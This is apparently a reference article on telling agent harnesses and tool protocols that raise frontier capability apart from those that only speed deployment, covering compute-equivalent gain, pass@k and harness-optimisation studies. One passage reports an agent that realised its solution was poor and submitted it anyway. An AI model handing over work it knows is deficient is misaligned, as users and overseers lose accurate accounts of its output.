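# Raising Frontier Agent Capability versus Speeding Agent Deployment

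## Two kinds of acceleration

An AI agent is a language model working inside ordinary software that carries out the actions the model's text calls for, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. Along with new models, developers release new versions of this software and of the standards that connect it to other systems. Some of this work lets agents do things no agent could do before, while some of it brings existing agents to more users and more software sooner. People often confuse the two because agents get more done in both cases, and one product can have both effects. But judging whether a new tool brings more powerful AI closer, helps a rival developer or adds to risk requires knowing whether it extends what agents can do, speeds up their deployment, or both.

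The question comes up most often about harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent, and tool-connection protocols, the shared standards that connect agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, has produced a prominent example of each. It published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). It released its harness, Claude Code, as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025 with *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), and made it generally available on 22 May 2025. Willison, a programmer, took live notes at the launch event that day.

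### One bug, one ticket

Suppose a company's payment page crashes whenever a customer leaves the coupon field empty. An engineer tells an agent to fix the bug and then record the result in the company's issue tracker, the database where staff log bugs and fixes.

The model is the trained network, with fixed weights (the numbers set during training). It takes in text and returns text. If the engineer pastes the faulty function into a chat window, the model may well return a correct one. On its own it cannot search the company's code for the function, run the tests or save the change, so the engineer has to do that by hand.

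A harness automates this manual work. It sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that runs the test suite. The harness executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model's next call may read a file, and the one after that may make an edit. This continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness hits a limit on steps or cost. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent harness as "the system that enables a model to act as an agent", and gives Claude Code as an example.

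In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define a harness as everything in an agent except the model. They read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found the same seven parts in each, though sometimes in minimal form: the loop just described, the link to the model, tools, memory and context management, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and a way to add extensions. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python and has one tool, a command shell. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin ecosystem.

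Many writers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (its instructions, tools and output format) and "harness" for the layer that calls the model and handles its tool calls. Barbaste and colleagues, when they distinguish the terms at all, use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it. An evaluation harness is a separate system that runs an agent through a set of tests and grades the results.

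Once the bug is fixed, the agent still has to file the ticket in the tracker, which is somebody else's software. To use the tracker, the harness needs a specification of which operations it offers, what information each one requires and how to log in. Without a connection to the tracker, the agent can only draft the ticket's text for the engineer to paste in. A programmer can write a connector between this tracker and this harness, which was the usual solution before shared standards. When Anthropic announced MCP, it complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. A tool-connection protocol replaces that one-off work. The tracker's owner publishes one server, a program that offers the tracker's operations in a standard format, and any harness that follows the standard can discover and call those operations.

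The application that hosts the model runs the agent, not the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to MCP's *Architecture* (2025), the host keeps the full conversation history and handles orchestration, and a server receives only the information it needs. MCP's *Architecture overview* lists Claude Code as one such host, and leaves each host to use its model and manage the context from servers in its own way. Barbaste and colleagues accordingly classify MCP as one of several ways to extend the harness.

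Besides letting an agent file tickets, the protocol can help the harness fix bugs. The *Architecture overview* gives an example in which a code editor connects to Sentry, an error-monitoring service. An agent with a similar connection could read the crash record before changing the code, which might determine whether its fix is correct.

### The distinction in symbols

The symbols that follow are this reference's own. Fix a set of tasks, for instance a thousand bugs like the one above. Let P(m,h) be the success rate of model m in harness h on those tasks, where h includes whatever tools the user has connected. The rate has to belong to the pair. A bare model has no success rate at repairing a live codebase, and Anthropic makes the same point about testing: whoever evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model working together. Then let P* be the highest P(m,h) that anyone can reach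 with the models and harnesses that exist:

P* = max P(m,h), over all existing m and h.

A capability gain is a rise in P*. A deployment gain leaves P* unchanged but increases the number of uses, makes them happen sooner, or moves users from poor setups to the best existing one.

Suppose a thousand teams have one bug each. A hundred teams use the best existing setup, which succeeds 60% of the time, and the other nine hundred use home-made setups that succeed 30% of the time. On average, they fix 60 + 270 = 330 bugs. If ten of the well-equipped teams get a new harness that succeeds 70% of the time, P* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, which is a large capability gain, but the average total rises only to 331. If instead the nine hundred teams switch to the existing 60% setup, the total rises to 600 while P* stays at 0.6. Total output is therefore a poor guide to which kind of gain has occurred, and the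 number of users or downloads is a worse one.

The maximum in the definition of P* covers only existing harnesses. If it covered every harness that somebody could write, no new harness could ever raise P*, because the maximum would already include it. An overhang is capability that present models do not yet show but could with modest further investment. A harness that realises some of it counts here as a capability gain.

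The other is "anyone", which includes the developer's own staff. When Anthropic previewed Claude Code, it promised users "the same powerful tools we use to build and improve Claude". If that is accurate, the company was using the tool before the public could. So if Claude Code raised P* at all, it did so when Anthropic's engineers first got it working. The release in February 2025 was a deployment gain, because it gave outsiders a setup that insiders already had. P* measures what is possible anywhere, so this is the right way to date the advance, although most people would date it to the launch. Measuring what the public can do would require a maximum over public setups only.

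P* also depends on the tasks. Any harness with no link to the tracker has a success rate of zero on the filing step, and a protocol can raise that rate above zero for thousands of users in an afternoon. But a team that had written its own connector already had a rate above zero, so P* need not change for that step. It might change for other tasks, such as ones that draw on a dozen outside systems that nobody had bothered to connect by hand.

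### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

An older set of terms from AI auditing comes close to this distinction but doesn't quite match it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, introduced the terms in November 2023. It was published by Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The paper aims to trace the causes of an AI system's effects on the world so that auditors can check each one. Its central term is "affordances", which means the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world, such as internet access. It uses affordances to define three sets of capabilities.

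Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after using its current affordances to gain more.

Their first example is a trained model in cold storage. It has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability until someone loads and runs it. In another of their examples, a system such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so six-digit addition is not one of its contextual capabilities. If the system can browse the web, however, it can find and use an online calculator, which makes six-digit addition a reachable capability.

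In this scheme, giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues call affordances and absolute capabilities orthogonal. Training on a fixed body of text may greatly increase a system's absolute capabilities while it can still do nothing except predict the next piece of text. Releasing the system increases its affordances. They count the extent of a system's distribution, meaning how many people it interacts with and how far it is integrated into other systems, as an affordance in itself. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds concrete examples, including public deployment, open-sourcing, and access to the internet or to tools.

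Counting a rise in absolute capability as a capability gain and a rise in affordances as a deployment gain works well enough for distribution, but it fails for tools, as the six-digit sum shows. Suppose that no model anywhere can do such sums and that someone then gives one of them a browser for the first time. Its absolute capabilities have not changed, since they already covered what it would do with a browser. But an agent can now add six-digit numbers when none could the day before, so P* on that task has gone up. When the ten-thousandth user switches on the same browser, the change in affordances is identical, but P* stays the same. Whether the change is a capability gain or a deployment gain in such a case depends on whether any agent could already do the task, which the Apollo terms do not record because they describe one system at a time.

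The phrase "any hypothetical set of affordances" is also oddly broad. Taken literally, it includes a telephone line to a good mathematician. Absolute capability would then include nearly anything a system could get done by asking for help, and hardly any tool could add to it. Sharkey and colleagues presumably mean something narrower, but they do not say where the limit lies.

### Where does the harness belong?

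The harness gives the framework its hardest case, because Sharkey and colleagues classify it twice.

Early on, the paper explains why it refers to AI systems rather than AI models. It defines a system as the model together with other parameters, including system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's), scaffolding prompts and databases from which the model can retrieve text. These additions change what the system can do. According to the paper, a model that cannot mount cyberattacks may gain that ability once its system prompt contains the manual for the right software. Arrangements that feed one model's output into another likewise have "different capability profiles" from models without them. The paper later adds that a system's absolute capabilities differ from one system prompt to another, even though the weights are the same.

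In its discussion of affordances, the paper lists scaffolding again, alongside actuators (such as robot arms) and software interfaces, and states that, as a general rule, these leave absolute capabilities constant. This contradicts the paper's earlier treatment of scaffolding, in which a new harness does change the system's absolute capabilities.

The paper distinguishes scaffolding programs, which influence a system's affordances, from scaffolding prompts, which shape its capabilities. Hugging Face separates scaffold from harness in much the same way. In a working harness, the program and the prompt are hard to separate because most of what the program does is decide what text the model sees. For example, when the harness connects to the issue tracker through MCP, it requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a name, a description and an input format for each tool, which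 the host then makes available to the model. This single connection provides both a new way to affect the world, which is an affordance, and new instructions on how to use it, which are a prompt.

Context management is another example. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in. The company's engineers responded by adding context resets, which are code in the harness that affects only the prompt.

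If the contents of a harness don't fall clearly into either category, their classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only the weights, the harness is part of the environment, and a better one gives the model more opportunity to use capabilities it already had. A better harness produces a different, more capable system if the boundary includes the whole agent. Both boundaries are valid. An auditor who wants to know what someone could do with stolen weights will prefer the first, while one who has to approve a particular product will probably prefer the second.

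A result from early 2025 can be read as either kind of acceleration. SWE-bench Verified gives agents reported bugs from popular Python projects and checks each fix by running the project's tests. In the appendix to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet announcement, Anthropic reported two scores for the model on the same 489 problems. The model solved 63.7% with a simple harness and one attempt per problem, and 70.3% with a more elaborate setup. The second setup had the model make several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke tests visible in the project, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

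Both runs used the same weights. On one reading, the ability behind the extra 6.6 percentage points was already in the model, since the correct fix had to appear among its attempts before anything could select it. The filter and scoring model only elicited that ability, meaning they got the model to show reliably what it could do some of the time. On the other reading, the weights, filter and scoring model together form a new system that solves more problems. The scoring model is itself a trained network, so some of the improvement may come from it rather than from the software.

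The notation doesn't settle this dispute automatically either, but it shows what to measure. Whether those 6.6 points were a capability gain depends on whether any other pairing of model and harness had already reached 70.3% on the same problems. If one had, the arrangement brought Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to an existing level; otherwise, P* rose. The size of that rise could be estimated, for example, as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Anthropic claimed the best results to date on the benchmark, but comparisons between developers' own figures are rough. Its appendix describes other harnesses that retried problems or generated up to forty candidate fixes, and a difference in the number of attempts can look like a difference in quality.

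An answer for one model also does not carry over to the next. In 2023 Sharkey and colleagues judged that the systems of the day were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, and expected that slightly more capable ones might gain enormously from it. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the opposite change. Harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and those assumptions can become outdated as models improve, so a component that was once essential may end up doing nothing. The same hundred lines of code could therefore be useless with one model, raise P* with its successor, and be useless again two generations later. Classifying a harness requires running it with a particular model and comparing the result with the best that anyone could already get.

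## Testing whether a tool raises capability

A tool can raise a benchmark score by letting the model solve tasks it could never solve before, making it fail less often on tasks it sometimes solved, or giving it more tries. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the tool raises capability. Researchers tell these explanations apart by converting the improvement into training compute, giving each setup many attempts at every task, or holding cost equal across setups.

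### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a trivia quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted a common unit for such gains and chose training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

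1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance p without the tool.
2. Measure the performance p′ of a model trained with the same C, this time with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an efficiently trained model would need to reach p′ without the tool.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solves 40% of a set of programming problems, and 55% with a new harness. If each doubling of training compute adds five points without the harness, reaching 55% would take three doublings, so C′ is 8 × 10²⁴ and the CEG is 8. If each doubling added only one point, it would take fifteen doublings, and the CEG would be about 33,000, even though the harness adds the same fifteen points. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean only that extra training compute improves performance little.

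"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" measures an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much. It estimates CEGs from published results rather than new experiments, using cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. Such a case usually gives a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those questions is above 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could call a translation tool.

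These are their figures for tools, prompting and scaffolding, all from systems of 2020 to 2023:

| Technique | What it adds | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | A web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1 |
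| Memory retrieval | Lookup of similar text | Over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Tree of Thoughts | A search through candidate reasoning steps | Too little data | None | 100 |
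| Parsel | A program split into functions, with tests of their combinations | Too little data | No estimate | No estimate |
| Agents (LATS) | Subtasks, memory and learning from failed attempts | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |

The last row of the table is the closest to a modern harness. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) explores a tree of possible actions, runs the code it has written and feeds notes on its failures into later attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, although outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly ten times GPT-3.5's. Based on its design, LATS makes up to 80 model calls, with two calls for each of five candidates at up to eight levels.

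Most of these gains are narrow. A calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to help with all kinds of tasks, so a CEG of 20 on one benchmark does not make a tool as useful as 20 times the training compute. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the effect of chain of thought using more recent models, they found smaller gains than the table shows.

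More seriously for harnesses and protocols, a CEG is undefined when the bare model cannot do the task at all. A model with no connection to an issue tracker cannot file a ticket there however much it is trained, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this for agents that run code or browse the web, and suggest comparing one agent architecture with another instead. A CEG also does not show whether P*, the best success rate anyone can reach, has gone up. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, but to raise P* it would have had to beat GPT-4 in the best agent harness of the day.

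Eli and Joel tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, but concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that forecasting would need new experiments. Step 3 requires a trustworthy curve from training compute to performance, and a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains why such curves are unreliable. Developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run. The value of an improvement can also change with scale. In one experiment the post describes, a change of architecture had the same effect as multiplying compute by 6.3 in small training runs and by 26 in runs thirty times larger. A CEG for a current harness would therefore be a rough order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

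### One attempt or many

Counting successes over repeated attempts needs no such curve. The measure pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that fixes a particular bug in 30% of its attempts has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a new harness raises the rate to 80%, the agent's pass@1 rises by 50 points but its pass@10 rises by less than three, because ten attempts nearly always included a correct fix already. That harness mainly elicits an ability the model already had. If the agent failed to fix a second bug in several hundred attempts with the old harness but fixes it one time in five with the new one, the new harness has expanded what the agent can do.

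Two agents with the same average score can differ in which tasks they are able to solve. An agent that scores 30% on a benchmark might solve each task on 30% of its attempts, or it might solve 30% of the tasks every time and the rest never. Its pass@10 is 97% in the first case and 30% in the second.

Researchers don't know p in advance, so they record n attempts at each task, count the c successes, and work out how often k attempts drawn from that record would include a success:

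pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

With three successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

The comparison comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the reasoning abilities of models trained this way stayed within the bounds of the models they started from. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) formalized this idea by defining a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once given unlimited attempts. They call it capability expansion when training adds a problem to this set, and efficiency improvement, which this reference calls elicitation, when training raises pass@1 on a problem already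 in it.

Zhai and colleagues also argue that agents need a second budget, T, which is the number of rounds in which an agent can act and see the result. Their example is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find the director's name before it can look up the nationality, so it can't retrieve the answer with one search per attempt, however many attempts it gets. By this measure, reinforcement learning did expand the boundary slightly. On 100 two-step questions, with 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the trained agent solved five that the original never solved and failed one that the original had solved. This is thin evidence, but the second budget matters a great deal for harnesses, because the harness decides how many rounds the agent gets and what each round returns.

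This test can't easily establish that an agent never succeeds. An agent that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. With unlimited attempts, an agent could also succeed by luck, because a model that picks its words partly at random has some tiny chance of producing any answer. On a diagnosis test with a short list of possible diseases, blind guessing would find the right one within eight attempts about 31% of the time. A capability boundary is therefore meaningful only for a stated, finite number of attempts.

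### Elicitation and expansion in optimised harnesses

Kim, Seo and colleagues applied this test to harnesses most fully in *Elicitation or Expansion?* (October 2026). They used Meta-Harness, a method in which a coding agent reads earlier harness code, scores and logs and proposes revisions. Claude Opus 5 proposed up to 40 revisions in each run, while the weights of the model under test stayed fixed. On every benchmark, the researchers compared the model in its original harness, the same model in the optimised harness, and a stronger reference in the original harness. The reference was either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort. They ran each test task 64 or 128 times.

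Three of the five benchmarks give the model a fixed input and ask for a prediction: a disease from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease), criminal charges from the facts of a case (LawBench), and the starting chemicals of a reaction (USPTO). The model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the reference was its larger sibling GPT-OSS-120B. These were the success rates, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Attempts | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
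|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the optimised harness more than doubled the small model's pass@1, putting it 16 points above the larger model's. The larger model had caught up by the eleventh attempt. The small model had solved 53 cases at least once in its original harness. In the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others. Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so most of the gain was elicitation. When Kim and colleagues optimised a harness for GPT-OSS-120B itself, its LawBench pass@1 rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, while its pass@64 fell from 60% to 59%.

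The other two benchmarks let the agent act and see results, which gave the harness more room to help. HotpotQA asks questions that require linking facts from different Wikipedia articles. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness restated the question as its second search query, so in 128 attempts the agent never reached the article on George Litto and reported that the sources did not mention the producer. More attempts with that harness would probably not have helped. The optimised harness searched for the newly found name and reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the agent answered correctly in 122.

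But the gains tended to shrink on hard questions, and in one case they reversed. With a looser limit on searches and model calls, an optimised harness helped the small model Qwen3-8B beat the four-times-larger Qwen3-32B in overall pass@1 on HotpotQA. On easy questions, the lead held at 128 attempts. On hard questions, the optimised harness beat the small model's original harness at pass@1 but fell below it at pass@128. The agent could no longer solve at least some hard questions that it used to solve occasionally, even though its overall pass@1 rose.

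Under the standard limits, the small model solved 70.7% to 73.2% of hard questions within 128 attempts using the optimised harnesses, compared with 70.7% using the original. The larger model solved 78.0%. None of the 40 candidate harnesses from one run raised the small model's score on hard questions above the larger model's at any number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues re-ran the optimisation with more weight on hard questions, pass@1 on those questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but pass@128 did not change. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, in which case the gap at 128 attempts would be two or three questions.

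AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone and web applications, gave better evidence of expanded capability. The share of its hard tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved within 128 attempts at medium reasoning effort rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. At best, this equalled the same model's score in the original harness at high reasoning effort.

The optimised harnesses also transferred poorly to new benchmarks. Kim and colleagues applied the harness they had tuned on the three prediction benchmarks to three new ones, where its pass@64 was 6, 8 and 11 points lower than the original harness's. One cause was in the harness's code, which chose a prompt allowing several answers separated by semicolons when a dataset had many short labels. That prompt suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but it produces invalid answers on a banking benchmark that accepts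 exactly one.

The scoring method can also make a tool seem to raise capability when it doesn't. Exact matching marks the answer "Marcy Playground was formed first" wrong if the key is "Marcy Playground". By this measure, Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, so Kim and colleagues switched to a judge that accepts correct answers inside longer sentences. Under exact matching, a harness that only got the model to leave out the extra words would have looked like a large improvement.

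These results cover only fairly small open models, one optimisation method and simple starting harnesses. They also measure expansion relative to the original harness, which is a lower standard than P*. For example, the *Blow Out* question went from impossible to easy for Qwen3-8B, but many other agents could presumably have answered it already.

### Comparison at equal cost

A harness that keeps the best of five attempts will usually beat one that makes a single attempt, and so will a short loop that calls the model again whenever a test fails. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

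Kapoor and colleagues compared three published agents, including LATS, with trivial alternatives on HumanEval. One alternative, which they called warming, asks the model for a solution up to five times, increasing the randomness slightly each time, and stops when the code passes the example tests. Warming's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. LATS, which had a CEG above 10 on this benchmark, cost over 50 times as much as warming. The researchers say planning and reflection may still help on harder programming tasks.

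Such a loop is itself a harness that anyone can write in minutes, so its score should be included in the maximum that defines P*. A more elaborate harness raises P* only if it also beats the loop when both have the same budget. The higher of Anthropic's two SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from several attempts per problem, so it too should be compared with a loop given the same budget.

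In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this check to automatic harness revision. They gave each method a budget of five on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. A single run in the starting harness solved 68.2% of tasks. Five parallel runs, with the model choosing among its own answers, solved 72.3%. With harness revision, the models solved 67.4%, slightly less than in the single run.

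All the methods did better with access to the tasks' tests, but revision still did not outperform parallel runs. Parallel runs reached 82.0%, while the revision method reached 79.0% even when the tests were used to pick the best of its five attempts. The researchers also revised harnesses using 45 tasks, used ten more to choose among them, and tested the chosen harnesses on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after revision.

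The result was the opposite on games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and it scores agents by how efficiently they act compared with people. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Wang and colleagues compared an agent that refined its play in a fixed harness with one that could also rewrite its own memory, skills and tools. Allowing these rewrites raised the average score on the 25 public games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100.

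That is good evidence that writing tools contributed something repetition cannot. However, the agents were matched on actions rather than tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so the agent that wrote tools may have done more computing per move. The result also does not show a rise in P*, because the developers of VISTA, the harness from which these experiments started, had reported perfect scores on the same 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

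The result of a comparison depends heavily on which resource the researcher equalises. Two harnesses given one attempt each can still use very different numbers of tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with no significant difference in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold spread between harnesses in tokens per solved task, but a difference of only zero to eight points in success rate, on a sample of 50 tasks.

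A scaffold that uses more tokens can still be the cheaper way to get a result. In *GVS5H* (2026), a scaffold that plans and delegates the work raised the cost of running every model, roughly tripling it on average. With the scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the accuracy of a single call to the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra at under half the price. A buyer who switches gets the same accuracy for less money, which is a deployment gain.

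Equal-cost tests can also be too strict. Someone who spends a hundred times the usual budget and solves a problem no agent has solved before has raised P*, unless a plain retry loop would have solved it on the same budget. A result at one budget also does not carry over to another. The LawBench lead, for example, had disappeared by the eleventh attempt.

### Is elicitation a gain in capability?

The argument for treating elicitation as deployment starts with people who can easily check whether an answer is correct. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs needs one valid proof, and an attacker trying to crash a server needs one input that works. For them, an agent with a 30% success rate is already nearly as good as a reliable one. It succeeds after 3.3 attempts on average, and a harness that raises the rate to 80% reduces the average to 1.25, saving about two attempts. Like a price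 cut, the harness makes an ability they already had cheaper to use, and it also saves them time.

Pass@k assumes a checker that can pick out a correct attempt, though, and most work does not come with one. In the Terminal-Bench results, five parallel runs per task raised the models' scores by about 4 points when the models picked the best answer themselves and by about 14 when the tests picked it. By the pass@k measure, the models already had the ability behind the extra ten points, but nobody could have used it without the tests. Retrying also doesn't help when the first attempt sends the payment or deletes the file.

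Long tasks strengthen the case for counting elicitation as capability. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed. An agent that manages each step 30% of the time finishes the job about six times in a million, while one that manages 80% finishes it 11% of the time. An improvement that looks like elicitation on single steps is therefore, for practical purposes, expansion on the whole job. Here too, the answer depends on whether the agent has a checker. If it could test its work and try each step up to ten times, even the 30% agent would finish the job 75% of the time, averaging a little over three attempts per step.

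The same harness can be a capability gain or a deployment gain, depending on whether somebody could already get the result by checking and retrying. The definition of P* allows for this because P(m,h) is the success rate of the whole setup, including any checks and retries in the harness. An improvement in reliability is a capability gain if it raises the best success rate on a task above what any existing setup, including one with a retry loop, can reach for the same money. If a retry loop already reached that rate, the improvement is a deployment gain. For the engineer with the coupon bug, the test suite can reject a bad fix and the agent can try again, so a more reliable harness mostly saves time and tokens. But no test suite checks whether the agent described the fix correctly in the ticket, so a rise from 30% to 80% on that half of the job could be what lets the company leave the agent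 unsupervised.

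## What a harness adds to the same model

A harness raises P* only if a good model performs better with it than with the best existing harness. Researchers have looked for such gains by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness, and their results range from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 35 percentage points. Much of that range comes from particular steps in the agent loop, since a harness can prevent or cause a failure at every step.

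### The agent loop, step by step

The harness first builds the context, the text the model reads on its next call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it can't use anything the harness leaves out. If the crash log is no longer in context while an agent is fixing the coupon bug, the agent must find the log again or guess at its contents. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move in a puzzle game. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

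Many harnesses also keep a to-do list in the context to help the agent keep track of a long job, but this can backfire. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, observed Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code follow a four-step plan, realise only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway.

Next the harness calls the model, and the call can fail because the connection drops or the reply hits a length limit. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark and read transcripts to see where agents went wrong. Pi, a minimal harness with four tools, ends the run when the length limit cuts a reply short. An agent built on the openJiuwen framework instead prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

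The harness then runs whichever tool the model has called, if the call is valid. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Kimi K3 often called the edit tool without including the new text. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures to prevent endless loops. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi K3's faulty edits, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi K3 after it had completed its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

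A rule that blocks repeated calls can be essential for weaker models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested their own harness, Mingbird, with models small enough to run on a home computer. When they removed the rule, the average score of a model with 0.75 billion parameters fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent produced no output on eight of 18 tasks.

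The choice of tools also affects performance. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one at a time to the shell-only mini-SWE-agent and tested each addition on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a program from scratch to match a reference program's behaviour. Separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised the score by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

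After running the tool, the harness returns the output or an error message to the model. In an example from Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. It ran the image editor GIMP without a command to quit, so GIMP waited for input indefinitely. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so the model received nothing further and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds. The model worked out what was wrong, checked the image and finished the task in 11 minutes overall.

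Across ten pairs of matched runs in OpenHands and Pi, Li and colleagues recorded 192 failure signals, and the model began responding to 180 of them without any special prompt. The most common response was to diagnose or patch the fault, which resolved it in 116 of 133 cases. So the models could usually repair their own errors, provided the harness had returned an error they could read.

As the conversation grows, the harness has to shorten old context. The simplest method is to delete the oldest messages. The harness that OpenAI examined did this once the history passed 175,000 characters, but the agent can then lose the observations from which it learned the rules. Compaction replaces old messages with a summary, which works only if the summary keeps what the agent will need later. When Hu and colleagues added context compression on ProgramBench, the two models read 54% and 77% fewer prompt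 tokens, but their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The researchers attribute the drop to lost requirements and debugging details. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so some may have stopped too soon.

Delegating work to subagents is another way to keep the main context short. A subagent is a separate conversation with a model, which receives part of the job and returns a report. Hu and colleagues tested three subagents designed for ProgramBench, which studied the reference program, compared outputs with it and reviewed the submission. These subagents raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, more than any other single component did. Five general-purpose subagents, with roles such as requirements analysis and architecture design, lowered both models' scores. However, the specialised subagents contain advice for this benchmark, so their gains may not carry over to other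 work.

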